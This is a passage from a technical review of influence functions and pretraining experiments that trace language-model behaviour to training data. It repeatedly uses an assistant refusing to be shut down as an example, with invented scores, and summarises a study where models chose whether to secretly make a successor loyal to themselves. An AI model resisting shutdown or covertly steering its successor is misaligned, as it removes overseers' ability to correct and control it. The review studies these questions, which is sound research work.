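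The middle layers are a problem for a simple account of abstraction. In the 2023 study, the most thematic documents ranked highest in these layers. Consistent with that, Rizwan and colleagues found that a simple classifier was least able to recover a token's identity there. But the same layers failed the paraphrase test most often and were weak on several other tests of meaning. Evidently, a layer can lose information about exact words without clearly representing what a text means.

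These tests compare whole sentences, while influence scores compare activations at individual positions and discount the directions that are active in most text. A model could therefore fail the paraphrase test even if its most influential documents are related to the query by theme. The results also don't show whether dependence on words falls as models grow, but they count against the idea that themes replace words in larger models. The 52-billion-parameter model's list for the shutdown query also counts against this idea, because it still included a text with the phrase "continue existing".

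### A measurement that would decide

The existing evidence does not rule out a real trend, but nobody has measured abstraction directly while controlling for the other explanations. A suitable experiment would use a fixed list of queries and one random sample of the corpus, and score the influence of every sampled document on each query for every model. Raters would judge how closely each top document relates to its query in subject, situation or method, without knowing the model, the rank or the purpose of the study. The lists of top documents would not be filtered for apparent relevance, and random documents would be added to them to help identify raters who report connections to any document.

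Researchers could then estimate the effect of size from the ratings:

$$R_{qmd} = \alpha_q + \beta\,\log_{10}N_m + \gamma\,W_{qd} + u_m + \varepsilon_{qmd}$$

$R_{qmd}$ is the rating of document $d$ for query $q$ and model $m$, $N_m$ is the number of parameters, and $W_{qd}$ measures how many words the document and query share. The term $\alpha_q$ accounts for how difficult each query is, $u_m$ accounts for differences between training runs, and $\varepsilon_{qmd}$ is the remaining error. The quantity of interest, $\beta$, is the increase in relatedness for each tenfold increase in parameters among documents with the same word overlap.

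Separating $\beta$ from $u_m$ requires several runs of each size. Suppose ratings are on a five-point scale and runs of the same size differ with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one run per size, the difference between two models would have a standard deviation of about 0.42 from chance alone. Going from 160 million to 12 billion parameters is a 75-fold increase, so a $\beta$ of 0.5 would produce a difference of 0.94, which would probably be detectable. A $\beta$ of 0.1 would produce a difference of only 0.19, which would be too small to distinguish from chance however many documents the raters read.

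It would help to score only the completion tokens that all the models predict about equally well. Otherwise, stock phrases could drop out of the large models' lists simply because those models already predict them almost perfectly. It would also help to repeat part of the comparison with a different estimator and by actually retraining small models. Matlin and colleagues recommend this kind of check before rejecting an explanation, since a prediction can fail because the explanation of the data is wrong or because the scores are inaccurate.

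The trend would be a property of the models if relatedness rose with size under all of these conditions, but not if it rose with only one estimator or only in filtered lists. Pythia is the natural choice for this experiment because its training data are public and its smaller models have repeated runs. However, its largest model has 12 billion parameters, so a negative result would not rule out a change between 12 and 52 billion.

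## Tracing a fine-tuned model's output back to pretraining

When an assistant refuses to be shut down, we can ask why the model could give that reply at all, and why it refused instead of agreeing. Pretraining documents may matter for both, but the important ones may differ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a refusal and an equally long reply giving consent have these log-probabilities:

| Reply | Pretrained model | Assistant |
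|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −60 | −12 |
| Consent | −58 | −20 |
| Refusal minus consent | −2 | 8 |

Availability concerns the refusal's log-probability of −60. A random string of words of the same length might have a log-probability of −400, so pretraining has already made the refusal far more likely than most text. Selection concerns the assistant's preference for refusal over consent. The assistant favors refusal by 8 nats, making it about 3,000 times as likely as consent. The pretrained model favored consent by 2 nats, so post-training moved the difference by 10 nats. The size of that shift can still depend on pretraining, because the same post-training might have moved a different pretrained model by another amount.

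Grosse and colleagues claim to identify only which documents help make a response part of the model's "initial repertoire" for fine-tuning. For the shutdown query, a story that made refusal and consent more likely by the same amount would have ranked as high as one that made only refusal more likely.

Fine-tuning can greatly change which answers a model gives while adding little to what it knows. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the 560-million-parameter pretrained model BLOOM-560m with its fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ-560m. When the models were asked factual questions, the correct answer was among the pretrained model's top three guesses 5.08 percent of the time and among the fine-tuned model's 45.85 percent. When the models had to complete ordinary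 sentences stating the facts, the figures were 25.48 and 26.27 percent. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly improved the model's ability to follow instructions and use knowledge it already had.

### The identity shortcut

A common way to trace an assistant's answer is to use two models at once. The fine-tuned model generates the answer and supplies its gradient, while the base model supplies the document gradients and the curvature:

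$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top (G_{\text{pt}}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \log p(z;\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

Here "pt" marks the pretrained model and "ft" the fine-tuned one. Ruis and colleagues used this approach for arithmetic and slopes, and Matlin and colleagues combined two models in a similar way for their map of Dolma 3. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* justifies the approach by noting that the fine-tuned models follow instructions much better. It also states that the approach assumes the curvature term for fine-tuning is the identity matrix.

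Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive the matrix that this assumption replaces. Suppose an extra copy of a document shifts the pretrained weights slightly, and gradient descent then fine-tunes the model with step size $\eta$. If the fine-tuning loss has curvature $H_{\text{ft}}$, each step multiplies the shift by $I-\eta H_{\text{ft}}$. After $K$ steps, the shift has been multiplied by approximately

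$$S = \exp(-\eta K H_{\text{ft}})$$

Fine-tuning erases shifts in directions of high curvature and preserves them in flat ones. With $\eta K = 0.01$, for example, a shift keeps 99 percent of its size where the curvature is 1, but only 0.7 percent where it is 500. The shortcut sets $S=I$, which assumes that the whole shift survives fine-tuning.

Multiplying by $S$ can reverse a ranking. Suppose one document shifts the weights by 1 unit in the steep direction and another shifts them by 1 unit in the flatter one. If the answer's gradient is 2 in the steep direction and 1 in the flatter one, the shortcut gives the documents scores of 2 and 1. Multiplying by $S$ changes the scores to about 0.01 and 0.99.

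Steep directions are those in which the fine-tuning data strongly constrain the model, so the shortcut is likely to be least reliable for behaviors that fine-tuning teaches directly, such as how an assistant refuses a request. It is probably more reliable for facts and calculations that the fine-tuning examples rarely touch, especially after a short fine-tuning run with small steps.

The shortcut also doesn't score the fine-tuning examples. Ruis and colleagues justify this by citing evidence that supervised fine-tuning mainly enhances existing abilities. That justification is reasonable for calculating slopes but weaker for a refusal, where a few fine-tuning examples could determine which of two replies the assistant gives when it can already produce both.

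Pooling the data from both stages and applying an ordinary influence function would not solve this because, as Bae and colleagues point out, that approach assumes the final weights are optimal for both datasets. The model may have partly forgotten the first dataset while training on the second. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into segments, estimates the average gradient and curvature in each, and multiplies a document's effect by the matrix $S$ of every later segment. It can therefore track a pretraining document's effect through fine-tuning without storing every step. They used six checkpoints and tested models of up to 120 million parameters. They report that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods did, including for models trained in several stages. The amount of computation grows with the number of checkpoints, because each needs its own curvature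 estimate.

### The multi-stage influence function

Bao and colleagues derive a similar correction without following the training steps. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, and represent it as a minimization with a penalty for moving away:

$$\theta^{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$$

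As in an ordinary influence function, giving a pretraining document $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the pretrained weights at a rate of $\frac{d\theta^{\text{pt}}}{d\epsilon}=H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(z;\theta^{\text{pt}})$. This moves the center of the penalty, and the fine-tuned weights follow. At the fine-tuned minimum, the slopes of the loss and the penalty must cancel:

$$\nabla L_{\text{ft}}(\theta^{\text{ft}})+\alpha(\theta^{\text{ft}}-\theta^{\text{pt}})=0$$

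Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta^{\text{ft}}}{d\epsilon}=\alpha\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\frac{d\theta^{\text{pt}}}{d\epsilon}$$

The effect on the log-probability $f$ of an answer is then proportional to

$$\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top (H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(z;\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

The fraction of the shift that survives in a given direction is $\alpha/(\sigma+\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss in that direction. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, all of the shift survives in a flat direction, half where $\sigma=10^{-4}$, and about 1 percent where $\sigma=0.01$. The identity shortcut corresponds to an $\alpha$ much larger than every $\sigma$. Bao and colleagues leave out the constant factor $\alpha$ because it does not affect the ranking, so their scores do not estimate a change in nats.

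They approximate both curvature matrices with EK-FAC and include attention weights as well as the MLPs. They first select documents whose sentence embeddings are close to the query's, instead of filtering by shared words. This still excludes any influential document that the embedding model places far from the query.

Measurements on two models make it plausible that fine-tuning stays near the pretrained weights. For both BLOOMZ-560m and dolly-v2-3b (an assistant fine-tuned from Pythia-2.8b), the distance from the pretrained weights was at most 8 percent of the size of those weights. At $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the penalty would add 0.0184 to BLOOMZ's final training loss of 1.6132, and 0.0047 to dolly's loss of 0.8209. However, the real training runs had no such penalty, and a short distance does not establish that a shift in the pretrained weights would carry through to the fine-tuned model as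 the formula predicts.

In the main test, the researchers asked BLOOMZ factual questions and ranked candidate sentences by their influence on the correct answers. The candidates included sentences stating the fact, the best matches from BM25, sentences with the same answer, and random sentences. They ran three trials of 200 questions each. With damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, the multi-stage influence function ranked the sentences stating the fact higher than every other method did, including BM25 and an influence function computed only on the fine-tuned model. With damping of $10^{-4}$, its advantage over the other gradient methods was small, because heavy damping makes them all close to a plain gradient product.

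This is encouraging, but the comparison did not include the identity shortcut. The plain gradient product replaced both curvature matrices with the identity, and the single-stage function used only the fine-tuned model, so we don't know whether adding fine-tuning curvature to the usual shortcut helps, or by how much. Methods also score well on this test by finding sentences that state a fact, but Chang and colleagues found that other passages can raise the probability of an answer more.

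In a case study, Bao and colleagues asked dolly-v2-3b where fortune cookies originated, and it answered China. The most influential article they found in the Wikipedia part of the Pile, Pythia's pretraining corpus, was about fortune cookies but contradicted this answer. It says that they are not a tradition in China and probably derive from cookies made by Japanese immigrants to the United States. The article may have made both "China" and "Japan" more likely, since it connects fortune cookies with each country.

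In another case, the model wrote a toxic comment about Asians when the researchers prompted it to. The document ranked most influential was a jokey user-written definition full of stereotypes about Asians and Chinese food. The researchers estimated the pretraining curvature from about 0.33 percent of a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, and the fine-tuning curvature from the entire fine-tuning dataset. These two examples show that the method can run on a model with about 3 billion parameters, but they are too few to show how often it finds the right documents.

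### Many solutions to the same fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is difficult to analyze because the model has far more parameters than the data can determine. Many parameter settings fit the examples equally well, and which one training reaches depends partly on where it starts.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose the fine-tuning data require only that $w_1+w_2=2$. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount until their sum is correct:

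| Weights after pretraining | Weights after fine-tuning | $w_1-w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 |

All three models fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. But if the reply to a new request depends on $w_1-w_2$, they will behave differently, and the difference comes entirely from pretraining. Similarly, an assistant's reaction to a shutdown request could depend on pretraining if the fine-tuning examples never mention shutdown.

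The multi-stage formula works well in this simple case because the curvature is constant, with one steep direction and one flat one. It is less reliable in a large network because curvature changes during training. Grosse and colleagues point out that current influence functions do not model the optimizer's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others. They add that in a fine-tuned language model, this tendency reflects a complex body of information from pretraining, not just a general preference for simple or smooth solutions.

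### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Most extensions of influence methods to later training stages score data from one stage at a time. For supervised fine-tuning, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* uses EK-FAC to select influential examples, then compares changing their weight with rewriting their responses. The paper thus separates finding a useful example from deciding how to use it to change the model's behavior.

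In preference training, people or models compare pairs of answers, and developers often train a reward model to predict these preferences. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) scores comparisons by their effect on a reward model's loss on a small validation set. This set determines what the scores can detect. For example, a set that favors concise answers over long ones can help identify comparisons that led the reward model to prefer length. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also uses influence functions to remove noisy comparisons and train better reward models.

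Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a reward model. To score each pair for DPO, *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) takes the gradient of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, $g_w-g_l$, and multiplies it by the corresponding average over a validation set. Each pair also has a weight of $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin by which the model already favors the preferred answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero and about 0.05 when it is 3, so pairs the model has already learned receive low scores.

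In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples and receives rewards for them. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores each episode by the product of its gradient and the average gradient of a validation set, so that training can focus on the useful ones. The method applies to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

Such scores can look much better than they are. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior with a known cause in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A short supervised warm-up with 10 examples taught the model to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with the code "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, about half of the responses were then eligible for a bonus if they contained the code. An attribution method should rank the responses that received the bonus highly. The table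 gives the percentage of correct choices when each method selected as many responses as had received it:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behavior's gradient | 40.4 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Chance | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The second method does about as well as the first, even though it uses no information about the behavior. This is because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, and a group whose rewards are all equal has no effect on the weights. The bonus made rewards differ, so gradients were larger when it was active. Within that period, no method did meaningfully better than chance, partly because all responses in a training step shared one gradient.

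Nautiyal then computed separate gradients for newly generated responses and corrected for each response's fluency under the model. The results changed between runs, and even between two samples of responses from the same model. Gradients at the code's tokens were more consistent. In all three runs they resembled the gradient of the code in real responses, with similarities of 0.11 to 0.30. A target with the code placed artificially at the start of a reply had a similarity near or below zero.

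A removal test in a closely matched setup also illustrates how reinforcement learning can increase how often a model does something it has already learned. Removing the rewarded responses lowered the share of test prompts for which the model produced the code by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs, while removing random responses had no effect. In the first run, the model still produced the code for about 65 percent of the prompts because the warm-up had already taught it to.

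*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) comes closer to covering all stages. It retrieves influential texts from both the pretraining and post-training data of open models, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, and evaluates checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The retrieved texts can suggest which stage an expression of confidence comes from. Comparing how strongly each stage influenced it would also require accounting for how much of the effect of earlier stages survived later training.

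Reinforcement learning makes it harder to trace an answer to pretraining, because the pretrained model affects which responses are available to reward. Suppose training samples 4,000 replies to shutdown requests, and each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a certain kind of refusal. The refusal then has a 33 percent chance of appearing at least once. If some pretraining documents double its probability per reply, that chance rises to 55 percent. Those documents add only 0.69 nats to the refusal's log-probability, but they may determine whether it ever receives a reward. A formula that treats the post-training data as fixed cannot capture this effect.

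### Scoring the difference between two replies

To ask why an assistant refused instead of consenting, a researcher can score documents for the difference between the two log-probabilities. Let $f_A$ be the log-probability of the refusal and $f_B$ that of consent. Influence scores are linear in the query's gradient, so with the model and the curvature estimate held fixed,

$$\text{score}(f_A-f_B)=\text{score}(f_A)-\text{score}(f_B)$$

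The following scores are invented:

| Document | Refusal | Consent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a user ending an experiment with a chatbot | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Story in which a ship's computer begs to stay on | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Essay arguing that machines should accept being switched off | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.07 |

The transcript ranks first when documents are ranked by how much they raise the probability of the refusal alone. It helps the model with the dialogue format and the subject, but this raises the probability of consent almost as much, so the odds between the two barely change. The story ranks first when documents are ranked by how much they favor refusal over consent. One more copy of the story would raise the odds of refusal over consent by about 9 percent, while one more copy of the essay would lower them by about 7 percent.

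Subtracting one reply's gradient from the other's cancels what they have in common. If the gradients are $c+a$ and $c+b$, where $c$ is the shared part, the difference is $a-b$, so whatever a document contributes through $c$ disappears. Sindlinger and colleagues used the same subtraction for their pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Nautiyal similarly took the gradient of a sentence containing the code word and subtracted the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word instead.

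Subtraction also helps when one reply is almost certain. Suppose an assistant can only refuse or consent, and refuses 99 percent of the time. A document that raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.1 raises the log-probability of refusal by only about 0.001 nats but lowers that of consent by about 0.099 nats, so the difference between the two changes is the full 0.1. A ranking based on refusal alone could easily miss this document.

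The two replies should have similar lengths and styles. If the refusal is a polite paragraph and consent is the single word "Yes", documents may rank highest only because they make polite paragraphs more likely. Also, if the two scores have independent random errors of equal size, subtracting them makes the error about 41 percent larger, while the difference itself may be much smaller than either score.

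When the scores are computed on the pretrained model, the difference identifies documents that favored one reply before post-training began. To estimate which of those effects remain in the assistant, a researcher would have to combine the subtraction with SOURCE or the multi-stage function, and score the post-training examples the same way.

The result also depends on which alternative response the refusal is compared with. If the alternative is agreeing to be shut down, the most influential documents might be stories about machines that want to survive. If the alternative is saying that an AI has no preferences about being shut down, texts in which machines have feelings of any kind might matter more, including those in which machines gladly agree to be switched off. Using several alternatives would show which documents make refusal more likely in general and which matter only for one comparison.

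## Experiments that change pretraining and then apply the same post-training

Influence scores estimate the effect of changing the data. A more direct test is to train models on different pretraining data, give them all the same post-training, and compare them. Any difference then comes from pretraining or from chance, which is hard to rule out because most of these experiments train each model only once. The experiments change thousands or millions of documents at a time, so they can't trace a refusal to a single story. They can indicate whether a behavior depends on a few documents, on documents of a certain kind, or on a general skill that most large corpora would teach.

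### Reinforcement learning on known mixtures

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on math documents mixed with sets of worked problems. Each set has a recognizable format, so the researchers could tell which one a model's answer resembled:

| Set | Problems | Form of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Code |
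| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code, in a different style |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language |

They then used reinforcement learning on grade-school questions from GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The small model had been trained on all three sets and at first used all three formats. Within one pass over the questions, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's code format, and accuracy rose most during the switch.

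The reward does not depend on format, but a small difference in accuracy between formats can produce this result. Suppose answers in code are right 30 percent of the time and answers in ordinary language 10 percent, and that in each round of training the model uses each format in proportion to the number of correct answers it produced in the previous round. The odds of code over language then triple every round. If they start at 1 to 3, they reach 81 to 1 after five rounds.

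Accuracy doesn't always decide which style a model ends up with, though. One small model began with 62 percent of its answers in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28 percent in the style of TinyGSM, and ended up with the TinyGSM style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started from a similar split but ended up with the OpenMathInstruct1 style, even though its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate. Its final accuracy was lower as a result.

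The preferred format also depended on model size. With the same three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model switched to ordinary language, which was initially its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's code. So the part of a corpus that matters most for a behavior can change with model size. This evidence comes from training rather than influence scores, but it shows a change of format, from which we can infer little about abstraction.

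The content of the pretraining documents mattered as well as their format. The researchers tested the larger models on MATH-500, a set of harder problems that had not been used for reinforcement learning. A model pretrained with TinyGSM as its only set of worked problems improved from 4.8 to 9.6 percent after reinforcement learning, while one pretrained with OpenMathInstruct2 as well improved from 33.4 to 43.6 percent. The final gap of 34 points was mostly due to the difference in pretraining data, since both models received identical reinforcement learning. OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems modeled on the MATH training set, so the gap probably comes from a fairly specific kind of document.

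### Checking and backtracking

Models can also learn habits from documents. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Both models were poor at it initially, but after 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

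Even before this training, Qwen more often checked its results, gave up on failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backward from the target. To test whether these habits explained the gap, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on solutions that used them. Llama then improved as much as Qwen. Solutions with the same habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Filler text of the same length did not help, so extra length alone was not the cause.

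Gandhi and colleagues then made the change in pretraining. They sorted documents from a collection of math web pages by whether they showed the four habits, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups in the same question-and-answer format. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other, then applied the same reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen when trained on the documents that showed the habits, but improved only a little when trained on the control group.

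Because the amount and format of the text were the same, this is good evidence that the kind of document was the cause, and specifically the way of working it showed. The result fits the influence scores of Kou and colleagues, in which words such as "Wait" and "However" ranked high in math solutions. The amount of text was also very small compared with Llama's original corpus, although text used just before reinforcement learning may have more effect than the same text used early in training. The experiment covers only one game, in which backtracking is unusually useful.

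### How much early exposure is enough

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used invented word problems in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* to test how little pretraining exposure is enough. Each problem is a network of quantities, and the number of arithmetic operations sets its difficulty. The same network can be presented as a story about zoo animals or schoolteachers.

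The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. In one setting, the problems had up to 20 operations. In a second, the models saw only two-operation problems, and the researchers varied the number of these problems. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally, at all levels of difficulty.

When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of pretraining, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1 percent, they could solve even its 20-operation problems. If the percentages refer to tokens, the threshold is between 10 million and 100 million tokens of very simple problems. That is far more than a few documents, but none of this data contained anything like the hard problems. The models combined elementary facts about the second setting with a general skill from the first.

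The threshold probably doesn't apply elsewhere, since 8.3 million tokens were enough in the Countdown experiment. It depends on what else the model has already learned.

In chess, general skill seems to matter most. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, pretrained on human games and then taught to solve puzzles by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the loss at the end of pretraining predicted final performance well. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The loss is an average over many games, so it would be unlikely to predict performance this well if success depended on a few particular games.

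### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

The view behind these experiments is that pretraining gives a model an ability and reinforcement learning brings it out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the strongest version of this view, that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability that pretraining did not provide. Its main evidence is that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples raised a model's reasoning to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview. This shows that the model nearly had the ability already, but it cannot show that longer post-training never adds one.

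Researchers usually test the question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With a large $k$, pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@128 is 99.9 percent. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but pass@128 falls to 50 percent because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

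*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found, in Zhang and colleagues' summary, that trained models did better on standard math and coding tests with one attempt, but their advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers does raise pass@k, which suggests that new information can produce gains that rewards alone did not.

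However, standard tests are poorly suited to detecting new abilities, because pretraining already covers similar problems so well. Zhang and colleagues controlled this coverage by pretraining a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then tried reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whatever the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points on problems beyond the pretraining range. It improved even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost never succeeded. They counted an answer only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain. Training on problems that were far too hard did not work, because the model rarely earned a reward.

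*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* gives the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. The researchers used a synthetic language of rewriting rules, so they knew the whole pretraining distribution and could check every step of a solution. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped only at first.

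A repeat of the test used Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits. After post-training, the model found short solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely produced in 1,024. The learned shortcuts also worked with new variables and for a type of problem that training had never required. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that post-training only selects among existing answers.

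It is less of a problem for the milder claim that reinforcement learning builds on steps the model can already carry out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities arise this way. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It then gets all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts, and 1,024 attempts have a 3.7 percent chance of including a success. If training raises each step's accuracy to 95 percent, 16 attempts have a 99.9 percent chance. These numbers are consistent with calling the complete solution new and with calling its steps old. Shortcuts that merge several steps into one go somewhat beyond making existing steps more reliable.

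The length of training matters too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mainly taught a model the required answer format. About 86 percent of the growth in the model's internal features occurred in the first 50 steps. Another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even on a lenient measure, which suggests a modest gain in reasoning.

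The strong claim therefore looks wrong, but the milder one is well supported. The pretraining documents behind a new strategy may contain only its ingredients. An attribution search for a document that shows the whole strategy could fail because none exists, and the strategy would come partly from the model's own rewarded attempts.

### Random rewards and leaked test questions

The most dramatic apparent support for the elicitation view came in 2025, when Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards that had nothing to do with whether an answer was right. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became much more accurate even with random or incorrect rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, hardly benefited.

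A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever improved the answers must already have been in the model. Qwen may have been trained on a lot of text that shows useful reasoning habits, which almost any reinforcement learning then strengthened. Zhang and colleagues point to other experiments in which Llama models, after extra training on structured reasoning, responded to reinforcement learning about as well as Qwen models. If Qwen's training text does explain the improvement, the cause would be a kind of document, namely text that demonstrates reasoning.

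*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes a much more concentrated cause: Qwen2.5's training data contained the test questions. On this account, the model memorized many of the answers, and reinforcement learning made it recall them more often. The researchers tried three kinds of false reward. The first gave a reward of 1 at random, with 50 percent probability. The second rewarded every wrong answer and no correct one, and the third rewarded agreement with a wrong answer that the model itself often gave.

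They also wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) concludes from this that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems.

The result fits contamination well, and the researchers found other evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen test material. But the result doesn't rule out the first explanation. A habit of reasoning that helps with contest problems might not help with long calculations, in which case random rewards would fail on new arithmetic even if Qwen had memorized nothing. New contest-style problems would make a better test.

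In reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning problems that the researchers consider uncontaminated, because they do not appear in the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's training sources. The researchers look for the explanation in the training algorithm, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of a token. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Random rewards could therefore make a model more certain of what it already tends to write. The researchers warn that this helps only when the preferred answers are good, since a model can also become certain of poor solutions.

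The reply is only partly convincing, because a published list may be incomplete and using clean problems for reinforcement learning does not rule out leaked test questions. The argument for contamination has a similar weakness. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces memorization to particular layers, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. A question that the model had learned to solve without memorizing the answer would also meet this condition.

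Influence functions could help settle this. If Qwen memorized the questions, the top documents for its answers should repeat them, as they do for famous quotations. If it learned a habit, the top documents should contain other problems solved in a similar way. But Qwen's developers have not released the data, so outsiders cannot run the test.

### Texts about how AI systems behave

To test how pretraining affects a model's conduct, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the text about AI in the pretraining data. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text filtered with a blocklist to remove most text about AI, including fiction about menacing machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic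 documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The third model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the fourth model's described systems that behaved well.

The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and has to choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents for 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles, and none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training:

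| Pretraining text | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Removing text about AI from pretraining is the closest anyone has come to checking what Grosse and colleagues found for the shutdown query, where the most influential documents were largely science fiction. The removal reduced bad choices considerably but did not eliminate them, either because the blocklist missed some documents or because stories about people and companies teach similar behavior.

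The figures for article questions need some caution because, for each question, the corpus contained about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well. The model may partly have learned the answers. The textbook questions are a better test, and the improvement there was just as large. The model must therefore have learned something more general than a list of cases, though it may be only a simple rule for picking the nicer of two options. Documents about bad behavior had no effect on the textbook results.

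All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on documents about good AI chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text, so most of the difference from before post-training remained. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about bad AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target.

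Because of this reversal, a document about a scheming AI could raise the probability of a bad reply in the pretrained model but lower it in the post-trained assistant. An influence score computed on the pretrained model would then have the wrong sign for the assistant.

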